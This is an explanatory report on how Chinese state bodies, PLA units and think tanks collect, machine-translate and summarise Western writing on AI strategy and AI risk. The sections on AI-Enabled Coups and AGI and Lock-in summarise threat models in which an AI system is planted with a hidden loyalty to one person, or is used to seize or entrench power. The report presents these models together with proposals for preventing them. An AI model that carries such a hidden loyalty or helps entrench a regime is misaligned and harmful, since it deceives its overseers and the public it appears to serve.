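# How the Chinese State Monitors and Translates Western Writing on AI Strategy and AI Risk

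## Why it matters who reads Western AI writing in China

Chinese officials, scholars and journalists follow the foreign debate about artificial intelligence (AI), and some of what they read reaches the people who write Chinese policy. Most of that debate is public and in English. Researchers in the United States and Britain write forecasts, strategy papers and warnings mainly for Western governments, AI companies and each other, but they post them on public websites, where readers in Beijing can often see them the same day.

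Most Western writing on AI strategy and AI risk is harmless for Chinese readers to have, and many Western authors would welcome them. A small body of work is more awkward, such as analysis of how a government could use AI to make itself almost impossible to remove. Does the Chinese state read this work, and does it matter if it does?

Public evidence partly answers the first half of that question. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) examined 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four prominent Western essays on advanced AI. All four essays appeared to be freely accessible in mainland China. The Paper, a state media outlet, picked up two of them, and a state-backed think tank discussed another. Duff found no other pickup by state-affiliated bodies. At least a few people in state-linked institutions have therefore handled these essays, but it is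 much harder to establish whether anyone senior has.

Sheehan (2024) argues in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that the risks China's developers and officials see, and the safeguards they build, will affect the safety of AI well beyond China. Diplomacy makes Chinese readership of Western AI writing a little more important. In May 2026 the Chinese and American heads of state agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The Chinese side will come to those talks with some idea of what Westerners think about AI, and published writing is an obvious source.

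### Strategy, risk and lock-in

Writing on AI strategy treats the technology as a matter of competition between nations. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), for example, predicts AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks and discusses how states should behave as it approaches. Its central proposal is modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by striking its data centres. The paper also proposes keeping dangerous AI out of the hands of rogue actors and using AI to strengthen a state's own economy and military.

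Writing on AI risk covers what could go wrong whichever country is ahead. The standard reference is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts worked on it, with an advisory panel that includes nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The report sorts risks into malicious use (such as cyberattacks or biological weapons), malfunctions (including humans losing control of an AI system) and systemic effects such as lost jobs. China has closer ties to this literature than to the strategy papers. Sheehan notes that two leading Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, served as senior advisers on the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which Bengio led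 and which appeared in 2024.

None of the 2026 report's risk chapters is about rulers using AI to stay in power. A smaller literature covers this under the term AI-enabled lock-in, which means using AI to make a regime, or the values it imposes, very hard to displace for a very long time. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by a careers-advice nonprofit, gives three reasons why AI might make this possible when earlier technology did not. If machines do all the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings lose their force because the population has no labour to withhold. AI systems running a government could preserve a dictator's values indefinitely after the dictator dies. And if one power came to dominate the world, no foreign rival would remain to bring it down.

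Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman developed the long-run version of this argument in *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought's page on Carl Shulman dates to October 2022. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially any mental work a human can.) The goals of human institutions change over time because leaders die, successors disagree, and later generations reinterpret the founders' wishes. Software need not age, and routine error-checking can keep a stored record of someone's values exact. If AI systems built around such a record also ran the administration and the armed forces, an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, provided that no outside power was strong enough to overthrow it. The argument depends on people being able to build AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it. *AGI and Lock-in* argues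 that this kind of permanence is technically feasible, but does not predict that anyone will bring it about or set out a programme of safeguards.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, deals with a nearer problem, the seizure of power. Someone who stages a coup today needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom can refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI able to outperform top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence could remove that need in three ways. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to that leader. Someone inside an AI company could plant a secret loyalty, so that a system that appears to serve everyone in fact serves one person. Or a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself. They think the most likely plotters are heads of AI projects, heads of state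 and military officials, and that such coups could happen even in established democracies.

Unlike *AGI and Lock-in*, the coups report devotes a long section to prevention. On episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson summarised its main recommendations: AI systems should follow rules that stop anyone from using them for a coup, developers should be open about what their systems can do, and several parts of society should have access to the strongest capabilities. He also called for research on detecting secret loyalties that a human has deliberately hidden, and suggested that companies store copies of their models securely so that investigators could test them years later with better tools. Most of these measures require courts, legislatures, auditors or rival companies strong enough to check whoever controls the AI.

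A single essay can fall under all of these headings. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is mostly a survey of risks, but it also describes the Chinese Communist Party as having a clear path to an AI-enabled totalitarian state, and Amodei campaigns for limits on selling advanced chips to China. The headings are still useful because a Chinese official has different reasons to read each kind of text. A strategy paper indicates what a rival may do, a risk report describes hazards that China shares, and an analysis of lock-in may well describe the government the official works for.

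80,000 Hours, which wants more work on preventing extreme concentrations of power, concedes that publicising how small groups could gain such power might give power-seekers ideas. It might also set off a scramble if everyone comes to believe that everyone else is about to seize power. But publication could also put people on guard, and 80,000 Hours points out that almost everyone would lose from such a concentration, including most people who are powerful today. Davidson said on AXRP that he thinks the vigilance of staff at AI companies is what prevents a secret power grab.

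### The party-state

China's ruling party directs the government, and the two together are usually called the "party-state." The top body is the Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior party leaders under General Secretary Xi Jinping, who is also the country's president. The State Council is roughly a cabinet, and the ministries, including the Ministry of Science and Technology, are below it.

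The party also has its own bodies, some of which are regulators. The most important for AI is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which Sheehan calls the party's main internet regulator. It issued the country's first two AI-specific regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) places it directly under the party's Central Propaganda Department, so it can be expected to care a good deal about the content AI systems produce.

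Think tanks and university institutes surround these offices. Some of the think tanks belong to ministries, and many of these organisations employ people who advise the government. Carnegie Endowment (2025) names three such go-betweens in its account of CnAISDA, a new Chinese network for AI safety: Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council. Academics of this rank have more influence on Chinese AI policy than company executives do, which Sheehan contrasts with the United States. Their influence matters for foreign writing because professors who publish with Western colleagues are likely to come across it early.

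Sheehan also reports that several parts of the Chinese state are competing to lead on AI governance. Saying "the Chinese state read this essay" is therefore imprecise. It can mean that a junior analyst at an institute summarized it or that it reached a minister, and these have very different consequences.

### What "AI safety" means in Chinese

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so the Chinese phrase for "AI safety" also covers AI security, which English-speaking specialists usually treat separately. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) defines AI safety as protecting people from harm that AI systems cause, through accidents or misuse, and AI security as protecting the systems themselves from attack. Concordia AI, which tracks Chinese work in this field, writes "safety/security" where the context doesn't show which meaning is intended, and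 so does Sheehan.

Sheehan adds that *anquan* can also mean the control of politically sensitive content. A Chinese document on AI *anquan* may therefore be about preventing a model from helping to design a pathogen, a hacker from stealing the model, or a chatbot from discussing the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Some documents cover more than one of these meanings. For example, an early draft of a Chinese technical standard for generative AI included tests for political control of a model's output and also mentioned long-term risks such as AI deception and biological weapons.

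Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security", and their choice affects what English readers find. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a white paper from a major Chinese think tank is titled "AI Security", although the paper also discusses AI ethics and refers to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. An English reader searching for Chinese views on AI safety could easily have missed it.

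The best-known case is a sentence from the party's Third Plenum in July 2024, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead. The official English version calls on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", sounds more like a plan for regulation. Both translations use "safety", which Sheehan defends because the sentence follows passages on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosafety, while the plenum document covers AI-generated content in a different section. He concludes that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though he could not establish which ones. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while a commentary in the party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, came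 much closer to Western concerns about the most advanced models.

The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, takes a darker view of the official vocabulary, arguing that the Chinese government's definition of AI safety puts the security of the regime above human wellbeing. This fairly describes the early rules on algorithms, which required "safety/security evaluations" meant largely, on Sheehan's account, to keep politically sensitive material from spreading. It fits the plenum sentence less well. Both readings are probably right about different documents, and a reader cannot tell from the word alone which one applies.

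Chinese writers also use the ambiguity to argue for opposing positions. Policy advisers like to quote an old party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, which makes *anquan* a reason to build AI faster. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a scholar at Tongji University has used the ambiguity for the opposite purpose, arguing that the state should classify existential risks from AI as a matter of national security. A Western essay on "AI safety" takes on both meanings when translated, so an official whose job is to protect the party's rule could plausibly read it as being about that job.

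### What outsiders can see

Evidence about Chinese readers comes mostly from what China chooses to publish, and most of that is articles and social media posts. These can show that someone read a Western text closely enough to summarise it, and view counts roughly indicate the size of the audience. Public think tank reports can show the same about specialists. Regulations and party decisions record what the state finally did, but usually not where the idea came from.

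The leadership's discussions are less well documented. AI Safety in China reported that in April 2025 the Politburo held its first meeting dedicated to AI since 2018. Outsiders know such meetings mainly through readouts, the official summaries that state media publish afterwards, which give the conclusions but not the discussion that led to them. Texts of experts' lectures to officials sometimes become public too, and these are closer to what the officials heard.

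Much of the rest is not public. Chinese institutions write restricted "internal reference reports" for officials, and the military and intelligence services produce classified studies. Outsiders cannot count these documents or check which foreign authors they cite.

Researchers fill the gap by inference, and some inferences are much better than others. Wen Gao, who runs a major Chinese AI laboratory, lectured the Politburo on AI at the 2018 session. In 2021 Gao co-authored a paper warning that a self-improving AI would by default end in catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. This is weak evidence that the Politburo heard the same warning, because the paper came three years after the lecture, and Sheehan says it was unclear at first whether such concerns had entered government deliberations at all. Shared wording is stronger evidence. A committee of the Ministry of Science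 and Technology wrote in 2021 that AI should always remain under human control, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the demand almost word for word in October 2023. The repetition is decent evidence that the idea moved upwards inside China, but weaker evidence that it came from abroad, because by 2021 the idea was common among AI researchers everywhere.

A lack of public discussion is even harder to interpret. Duff's collection has only six Chinese articles about *Superintelligence Strategy*, but more than 20 about each of two other essays. Duff suggests that deterrence between the United States and China is a more sensitive subject, and a duller one for readers interested in technology. If sensitivity does limit public discussion, it will do so most for writing on how regimes entrench themselves, which is about as sensitive as a subject can be in China. Finding almost no Chinese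 articles about *AGI and Lock-in* could therefore mean either that nobody in the party-state has noticed the paper or that those who have write only for internal readers.

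## How the Chinese state collects and translates foreign writing

Chinese officials who write only for internal readers get foreign texts from state offices. These offices are easier to study than the people who read the texts, because the offices publish textbooks, advertise contracts and file patents. These records show a large state service for collecting foreign knowledge that dates back to the 1950s. The service developed around science and weapons, so it is unclear how much writing on AI policy or AI risk passes through it.

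### The system as CSET described it in 2021

The usual starting point in English is *China's STI Operations* (2021), by William Hannas and Huey-meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It describes China's science and technology intelligence (STI) system, through which the state collects and analyses foreign research and policy, mostly from open sources such as journals, patents, conference papers and websites. Hannas and Chang trace the system to 1958 statutes and put its workforce at about 100,000, counting collectors, analysts and field operatives. Central authorities direct the system, but separate organisations at every level do the work.

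American agencies mostly use open sources to support secret reporting, whereas Hannas and Chang found that Chinese agencies turn to open sources first. They think language may partly explain this. The Chinese word *qingbao* (情报) covers both "information" and "intelligence", so someone who summarizes foreign journals and someone who studies foreign missiles can both call their job *qingbao* work. Much of the system is closer to ordinary library work, which can sound like espionage when *qingbao* is translated as "intelligence".

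The main civilian body is the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC). *Scientific and Technological Information Activity in China*, a translated chapter of a 1986 government white paper, places ISTIC at the core of a network that included 33 institutes under the ministries and commissions of the State Council. The military equivalent is the China Defense Science and Technology Information Center. *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019) reports that both acquire foreign documents.

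### From a request to a reader

Hannas and Chang found that an order to concentrate on a broad class of technology usually starts as a State Council directive. Ministries then issue policies to carry it out, and the same theme appears at international conferences and in the minutes of overseas Chinese professional associations, typically with a citation of the original directive. However, Hannas and Chang could not normally trace the collection of a particular technology back to the office that requested it.

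Chinese companies and laboratories make requests too, and "science and technology diplomats" act on many of them. *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021), another CSET study, counted more than 140 of these diplomats in embassies and consulates across 52 countries. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which employs them, asks organisations in China to describe on forms the technical results they need. It keeps the answers in databases and shares them with the diplomats, who look for foreign companies, universities and researchers able to help. The diplomats' finds go into a monthly bulletin.

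Collectors can get most published writing from libraries, databases and the web, without help from diplomats. Huo and Wang (1991) explain how to collect such material in *Sources and Techniques of Obtaining National Defense Science and Technology Intelligence*, a textbook that grew out of a master's course at the military information centre. They estimated that open sources could supply about 80 per cent of the intelligence the Chinese military needs, according to a magazine article reported by the Taipei Times (1999). The figure is a practitioners' rule of thumb and is 35 years old, but it helps explain the preference for open sources.

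Staff then have to translate the material, summarize it and judge its value. Liang (1998), writing from a Chinese electronics institute, argued in *On Methods and Practice of Military Intelligence on Electronic Sciences & Technologies* that good work depends on plentiful sources and able analysts. For a long time, the routine work was slow. In *Private Eyes* (2023), Zoe Haver of the security company Recorded Future describes a 2020 tender from the Academy of Military Science, a research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The academy wanted software because its intelligence staff were still browsing foreign websites, pasting text and translating it by hand.

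The finished products go to "customers" ranging from military commanders to ordinary companies. A state centre in Shenzhen claims to analyse all the major global databases of scientific literature with AI models. Anyone in the city can use its tools for free, according to CSET's *International Science and Technology Information Center* (2024), a translation of the centre's description of itself. Military buyers, by contrast, tend to want the material on a closed internal network that staff can search.

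CSET reports that managers care a lot about metrics and contact with customers, and Huo and Wang devoted a whole chapter to studying what customers need. In another chapter of their textbook, *A Brief History of the Development of Collection Work*, they complained that collectors gathered large amounts of information for few consumers, while people working on the economy could not find what they needed. Collectors also won few awards, and some colleagues doubted that their work deserved awards separate from those for the hardware it helped to produce.

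The usefulness of reports on foreign technology is easier to judge than that of translated essays on AI strategy. Fedasiuk and colleagues examined 30 of the companies that the diplomats had recommended and found that Chinese firms had obtained technology from 14 of them, by licensing it, forming a joint venture, or buying the patents or the whole company. An essay on AI strategy leads to no such deal. Officials could count how many times other officials opened a translation, but this would not show that the essay had changed anyone's mind.

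### What the 2023 reorganisation changed

In March 2023 the leadership put a new party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, in charge of science policy. According to *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System* (Qian, 2023), the commission reports directly to the Politburo and has authority over the Ministry of Science and Technology. *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) describes the new commission and the reorganised ministry as the most important parts of the reform.

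The ministry lost much of its day-to-day work. Caixin Global (2023) listed five other ministries and commissions that were to take over management work and subordinate agencies. The administration for foreign experts was to move to a sixth, the human resources ministry. This separated the recruitment of foreign specialists from the rest of science policy. MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* describes a smaller ministry that no longer manages projects and concentrates on high-level strategy.

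The ministry is now smaller, but Asia Times (2023) argued that its influence had probably grown, because it runs the new commission's standing work and guides other ministries. If so, the people responsible for science and technology intelligence now work closer to the party's top leaders than they did when Hannas and Chang described them. A ministry focused on strategy may also have more use for foreign strategy papers than one that hands out research grants, though this is a guess based on the organisation chart. The workforce figure, the number of diplomats and ISTIC's position all date from before the reform.

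### How far to trust CSET

Hannas and Chang's 2021 study recommends that the United States build a counterpart to China's system, a National S&T Analysis Center, and cites China's success as evidence that such a system can work. A separate CSET proposal describes an independent body, modelled on the National Science Foundation and outside the intelligence agencies. According to The Washington Times (2023), Hannas, a former CIA officer, told a congressional hearing that American monitoring of foreign science was "frankly pathetic". Daniels (2023), in *CSET Analyses of China's Technology Policies and Ecosystem*, also urges Washington to give priority to open-source collection. These recommendations are more persuasive if the Chinese system is large and works well.

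The headcount deserves the most caution. In the 2021 study, it covers collectors, analysts and field operatives together. When the *Wall Street Journal* featured the research the following year, CSET (2022) summarised it as an estimated 100,000 analysts who watch science around the world, mostly in the United States. Readers who know only this more alarming version will overestimate how many people analyse foreign research.

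But sources other than CSET also show that the system exists. The Chinese government described ISTIC and the ministry institutes in a white paper decades earlier. *Dissemination of scientific information in the People's Republic of China* (Broadbent, 1980) covered the subject, including translation, for a Canadian development agency. Huo and Wang counted about 4,000 intelligence organisations in 1991. If that number had stayed the same, 100,000 workers would average about 25 per organisation, which is plausible but cannot replace an actual count.

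Chinese insiders were also less impressed with the system than CSET is. Huo and Wang described overlapping organisations that each defended their own "library", with little coordination between departments and too little money for increasingly expensive books. Hannas and Chang concede in their 2019 report that much of China's wider network for acquiring technology is "disorganized and duplicative", although they count open-source procurement among its well-organised parts. In remarks that CSET reproduced, Hannas also called gathering open material "arguably the most benign aspect" of the effort. China almost certainly has a large, long-established collection system, but it is much less certain how many people work in it today and how good their work is.

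### Military open-source collection

More detail is available on military collection, because a unit buying a service has to tell bidders what it needs. Haver gathered procurement records from January 2019 to January 2023 and identified 50 PLA and defence industry projects that were very likely for open-source intelligence. The list is only a sample, and many entries are partly redacted. The buyers included the army, navy and air force, the Joint Staff Department, the Academy of Military Science and a military university.

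An army tender from April 2022 describes a single system for the whole process. Software would collect text, images, audio, video and PDF files from foreign websites, clean and translate them automatically, then convert the results and load them onto a local network. Users there could search by keyword, website or category and open the full text with its translation and attachments, so they would not need to read English.

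Private companies supply much of this foreign material. One of them, Knowfar, has a military translation centre and sells a database of foreign defence material. In 2019 a PLA psychological warfare base that reportedly targets Taiwan chose Knowfar without competitive bidding, because it wanted the company's translations on its own network. Techxcope, which calls itself a think tank, offers translations, summaries, trend tracking and briefs, and has a product titled "Artificial Intelligence and National Security".

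These buyers also seek material behind paywalls and on blocked websites. One naval entity ordered many foreign periodicals, including several from the British defence publisher Janes. In January 2023 a shipbuilding research institute sought specialists' help in reaching internet addresses it could not access.

Procurement records show what a unit wanted, but often not whether the product worked. Vendors also have an incentive to exaggerate. In 2026 a Chinese firm claimed to have tracked more than 100 American warships in a few days by comparing public ship and flight data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that American officials and former analysts doubted such firms could penetrate stealth communications, but worried about the trend.

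### Does it reach policy and risk writing?

There is little sign that civilian collectors gather Western writing on AI strategy or risk. The bulletins that Fedasiuk and colleagues studied contain 642 entries from 2015 to 2020, about half of them on biotechnology or AI. The entries describe technologies that a Chinese organisation might buy, license or invest in, such as an automatic floor-cleaning machine. A diplomat would have had no reason to list a paper on AI governance there, so we cannot tell from the bulletins whether any diplomat sent one home. Huo and Wang's textbook suggests that the neglect was broader, since in 1991 they criticised collection departments for concentrating on pure science and technology and passing over material that mixed it with economic or military questions.

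Military collectors read more widely. In 2019, researchers at an army logistics academy drew up a table of useful foreign sources, which Haver translates. It lists the White House, American national strategy documents, bills in Congress, and think tanks in the United States, Russia, Israel, Japan and India. In 2021, one PLA unit commissioned a study of the strategies of the United States, Japan, India and Australia. An army entity sought research the next year on how the main countries' think tanks are built and run, which suggests an interest in the institutions as well as their papers.

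AI appears in these records mainly as a strategic technology, alongside quantum computing and hypersonic weapons. Haver's summary of what PLA buyers want does not mention AI accidents, loss of control or the use of AI to keep a government in power. Judging by those interests, the PLA is much more likely to translate *Superintelligence Strategy* than *AGI and Lock-in*. The proposals in *Superintelligence Strategy* include sabotaging a rival state's AI project, which would interest PLA planners whether or not they care about AI safety.

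The speed of translation is harder to establish. The ideal evidence would be a dated official Chinese translation of a foreign AI strategy, since its date could be compared with the original's. The PLA records show only what buyers intended. In 2022 an army buyer asked a contractor to track, collect, translate and publish material on a redacted target every day, so it evidently wanted translations within about a day. Another asked for translations of Marine Corps documents and NATO manuals on developing operational concepts, but did not set a daily schedule.

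Public articles come out much later than internal briefs. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025) describes a May 2024 article by a PLA researcher on American military uses of generative AI. The article discussed a Pentagon programme that had reportedly begun in May 2023. The one-year gap is weak evidence of when the PLA first learned of the programme, since an internal brief could have appeared long before the article. For the same reason, the date of a Chinese journal article about a Western AI paper is a poor guide to when officials first had the paper.

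### Language models as translators and summarisers

Older software could translate a web page, but a person still had to decide what mattered and write the brief. PLA researchers are now trying to automate those steps too. In December 2024 an information centre at the Academy of Military Science filed a patent application for a language model that turns English-language websites into short Chinese news briefs. The applicants argued that general models lack the understanding and judgement that military work requires, so they proposed training one further for the task. They referred to Chinese models and to Western ones that anyone can download, including Meta's Llama.

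Another institute at the academy applied for a patent on a cheaper system in which large and small models work together to produce intelligence summaries quickly. An April 2025 tender from an unnamed PLA or defence-industry buyer combined real-time machine translation, precise human translation, video translation, and a large model that could answer questions and write reports in a single contract. The buyer evidently still thought some texts needed a human translator.

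Haver found three likely cases of the PLA or the defence industry buying generative AI for intelligence work, and fifteen more that were plausible but unconfirmed. The wider military was adopting AI faster. By late May 2025 Haver had seen more than 150 references to the Chinese company DeepSeek in procurement documents, although some repeated each other and none showed that DeepSeek was being used for intelligence. One contractor, TRS, says it has supplied an open-source intelligence model to several defence departments and two military universities. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found PLA experts who want to build DeepSeek into the whole chain from surveillance to command.

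Chinese specialists have published doubts about using language models for intelligence work. Researchers from the Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities wrote in 2024 that the models invented too much to be used directly for open-source intelligence. Models have improved since then, so this complaint may be out of date. Scholars at the police university warned that ChatGPT, an American product trained largely on English text, could carry "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work and weaken the party's ideological leadership of it.

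Haver points to the opposite danger, that models built to follow party ideology will make Chinese analysis less objective. This could matter a good deal for writing about authoritarian rule. In a 2024 tender, a shipbuilding institute asked for software that would filter out sensitive content while preparing documents for a model. The institute may have meant military secrets, political material or both. If such a filter removed passages about the party, an analyst could receive a summary of a paper on AI-enabled lock-in that read smoothly but left out the argument about China.

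State-linked users also have access to Western commercial tools. *New Report Shows How China Uses AI to Augment its Online Intelligence* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, discusses a June 2025 OpenAI threat report. FDD is mainly concerned that such tools could speed up Chinese efforts to recruit officials, soldiers and academics online and to influence public opinion. These efforts differ from summarising published papers, but they could target some of the people who write those papers.

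### What English still protects

English was never much of a barrier to Chinese specialists, many of whom publish in it. At most, it kept work from readers who depended on translators. Translators cost money, so offices had to choose what to translate, and a long philosophical paper from a small research group would have been a low priority for most of them.

Now that machine translation is cheap, being long or obscure does little to keep a paper from being collected and translated. The 2024 shipbuilding tender required software that could process at least 1,000 characters per second. At that rate, it would prepare a 30,000-word English report for a model in about three minutes. TRS claims to have collected more than 500 billion pieces of data from 196 countries and regions, and to support over 130 languages. Even if these figures are inflated, an office working at anything near this scale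 can translate everything and decide later what to read.

An author who posts an analysis of AI-enabled lock-in on the open web should therefore assume that Chinese state readers can read it in Chinese within a day. Putting it behind a paywall would make little difference, because PLA units already pay for foreign databases and journals. The author could keep the text private but would then lose most of its intended Western readers.

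Attention is still scarce. Huo and Wang's complaint about too much information and too few consumers probably applies even more to an archive that a machine fills every night. A well-translated document can sit there unopened for years. Someone has to search for it, or recognise its importance and write a note to a superior. In AI policy, think tanks such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under the industry ministry, do this work.

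## The think tanks that digest foreign AI policy

CAICT and CCID answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whose main interest in AI is a strong Chinese industry, and they read foreign material with that in mind. Other institutes have ties to the security services or belong to universities, and they look for different things in the same Western debate.

### The industry ministry's institutes

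Of the two, CAICT does more on AI safety. It plays a central part in national standards, safety testing and companies' safety promises, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT, launched AI Safety Commitments, which 17 Chinese firms endorsed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei. The firms promised, among other things, to give resources to safety teams and to test their models rigorously. CAICT then asked them to send details by 15 March 2025. *AI Safety in China #19* reports that CAICT cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy when it encouraged the firms to share how they evaluate risk.

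In each of those documents, an AI company sets out in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards it will need if a model has them. CAICT seems to have wanted the testing methods more than the advance commitments. Concordia AI compared the Chinese text with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024 and found that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis on defining thresholds of critical risk.

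CAICT also runs a testing platform called Fangsheng. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that a CAICT report on the platform prominently cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's worry about AI "taking over" humanity. One of the platform's benchmarks apparently checked whether a model's answers contained "appeals for rights". Jeffrey Ding noted in his newsletter ChinAI that CAICT's benchmark update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. CAICT may have run the other tests without publishing the results, but a reader who relied on the Hinton citation would overestimate how much of its published testing concerns an AI takeover.

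CAICT uses foreign regulation as a benchmark for industrial policy. In the foreword to its 2026 research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, CAICT observes that the major economies are putting their governance frameworks into practice and concludes that Chinese companies need a practical framework too. CAICT starts from the State Council's August 2025 plan to spread AI through the economy and argues that growth will last only if safety is built in.

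CCID is further from the safety debate. It does research and technical work for the government and coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, the Carnegie Endowment's study of CnAISDA (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). It also has a military-industry business. Its in-house magazine gives some idea of who sets the agenda. In one issue, CCID (2024) reports that its party committee, following the ministry's party leadership, had staff study Xi's statements on manufacturing and write more than 120 essays about them.

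In April 2025 one of CCID's institutes produced a slide report on artificial general intelligence. CCID (2025) uses the term for a coming product line rather than for superhuman machines, and forecasts smarter traffic lights and school tablets. A table of foreign policies lists the American Stargate project ($500 billion of data centres over four years), the European Union's InvestAI plan (€200 billion), Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, a Japanese subsidy programme for chips and AI, and the declaration from the Paris AI summit. Nearly all of the table is about how much other governments and companies are spending. The slide on challenges mentions privacy, bias, legal responsibility and models that give wrong guidance on sensitive topics, but not losing control of AI.

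Searches turn up no issue on AI in CCID's translation series, *Saidi Yicong* (赛迪译丛), though it would be a natural place for full Chinese versions of Western think-tank reports on the subject. The series may have carried such reports for subscribers or officials, but for now it is not evidence that CCID translates Western writing on AI strategy.

### Analysts close to the security services

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. The party's propaganda department approved CICIR's research centre on Xi's "holistic view of national security". In December 2024 the head of that centre's office published an essay on AI in the journal *Contemporary China and World*, and Concordia AI summarised it the following spring.

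The essay describes AI as the newest and most prominent field of national security. Its list of dangers includes attacks that trick AI systems, models that nobody can explain, deepfakes, AI-assisted hacking and social disruption. The list also includes falling behind other countries in AI development, so the essay treats a lack of safety and a lack of progress as parts of one problem. It rejects the idea that China can develop first and govern later. It recommends keeping AI away from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, making models easier to interpret, and setting up an international AI body under the United Nations.

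Most of this would fit in a Western risk report, but it is much less clear that the author took it from one. The arguments that Concordia AI reports rest on party documents. The author calls AI safety a key area of work for the next five years because the Third Plenum included it, and bases the international proposals on Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. An author writing for security officials has good reason to cite the party rather than a foreigner, so these citations are only weak evidence about what the author read.

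The essay did not explicitly discuss humans losing control of AI, but later in 2025 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reported that an expert from a leading national security think tank had warned of this risk. Foreign sources are easier to see in *China Information Security*, a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity body. In one of its four commentaries on an official AI safety framework, researchers at Zhongguancun Laboratory quoted Hinton and a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists who had met in Venice. Concordia AI takes this as a sign that such meetings influence Chinese experts who never attend them. That seems right, and the quotations are better evidence of influence than a shared list of risks.

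Military scholars study Western think tanks as well as their output. In *美国智库"安全与新兴技术中心"的人工智能研究*, Huang (2024) of the National University of Defense Technology examined CSET, the Georgetown centre that described China's own collection system. Huang sorts CSET's work into translations of Chinese documents and original research, mostly about competition with China, and traces how the centre spreads it through congressional testimony, public events and the press. Huang recommends that China build AI think tanks with similar influence over decisions. In this case CSET was useful as a model for organising research, and the opinions in its reports mattered mainly as a guide to American policy.

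### Tsinghua's summaries

At Tsinghua University, Xue Lan's Institute for AI International Governance studies how other countries govern AI and makes recommendations for China. CISS, also at Tsinghua, which Fu Ying leads, works on international security. Xiao Qian is vice dean of the institute and deputy director of CISS.

CISS's bulletin of "overseas information" shows more plainly than anything from the ministries how foreign work is digested. A typical entry gives the foreign author's name and job, the date and place of publication, a one-paragraph Chinese summary, a link to the original and the compiler's name. Recent issues have covered work from RAND, Brookings, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

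The bulletin's dates also give a rough idea of how quickly CISS summarises foreign work. The 6–7 November 2025 issue of CISS's *海外信息专报* (2025) covers an article that a Singaporean institute published on 27 October and a report from the Stimson Center in Washington dated 24 October, a lag of between ten days and two weeks. CISS was quicker in June 2026, when its issue for 10–12 June included a Brookings article from 8 June. The June issue also summarised RAND work on the race to AGI and on the deterrence scheme from *Superintelligence Strategy*. At least one institute with good government connections has therefore covered that scheme, though through RAND's treatment of it.

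The selection is uneven. In July 2024 CISS summarised an Atlantic Council article on how AI safety institutes should work together, followed by a *Forbes* column from an executive at a company called Digital Armour. The compilers do not seem to remove every criticism of China. The CISS summary of the Singaporean article kept its complaint that both Chinese and American AI policy deliberately avoid the question of AI in nuclear command systems. CISS posts these bulletins on its website, but they do not show which officials, if any, receive them.

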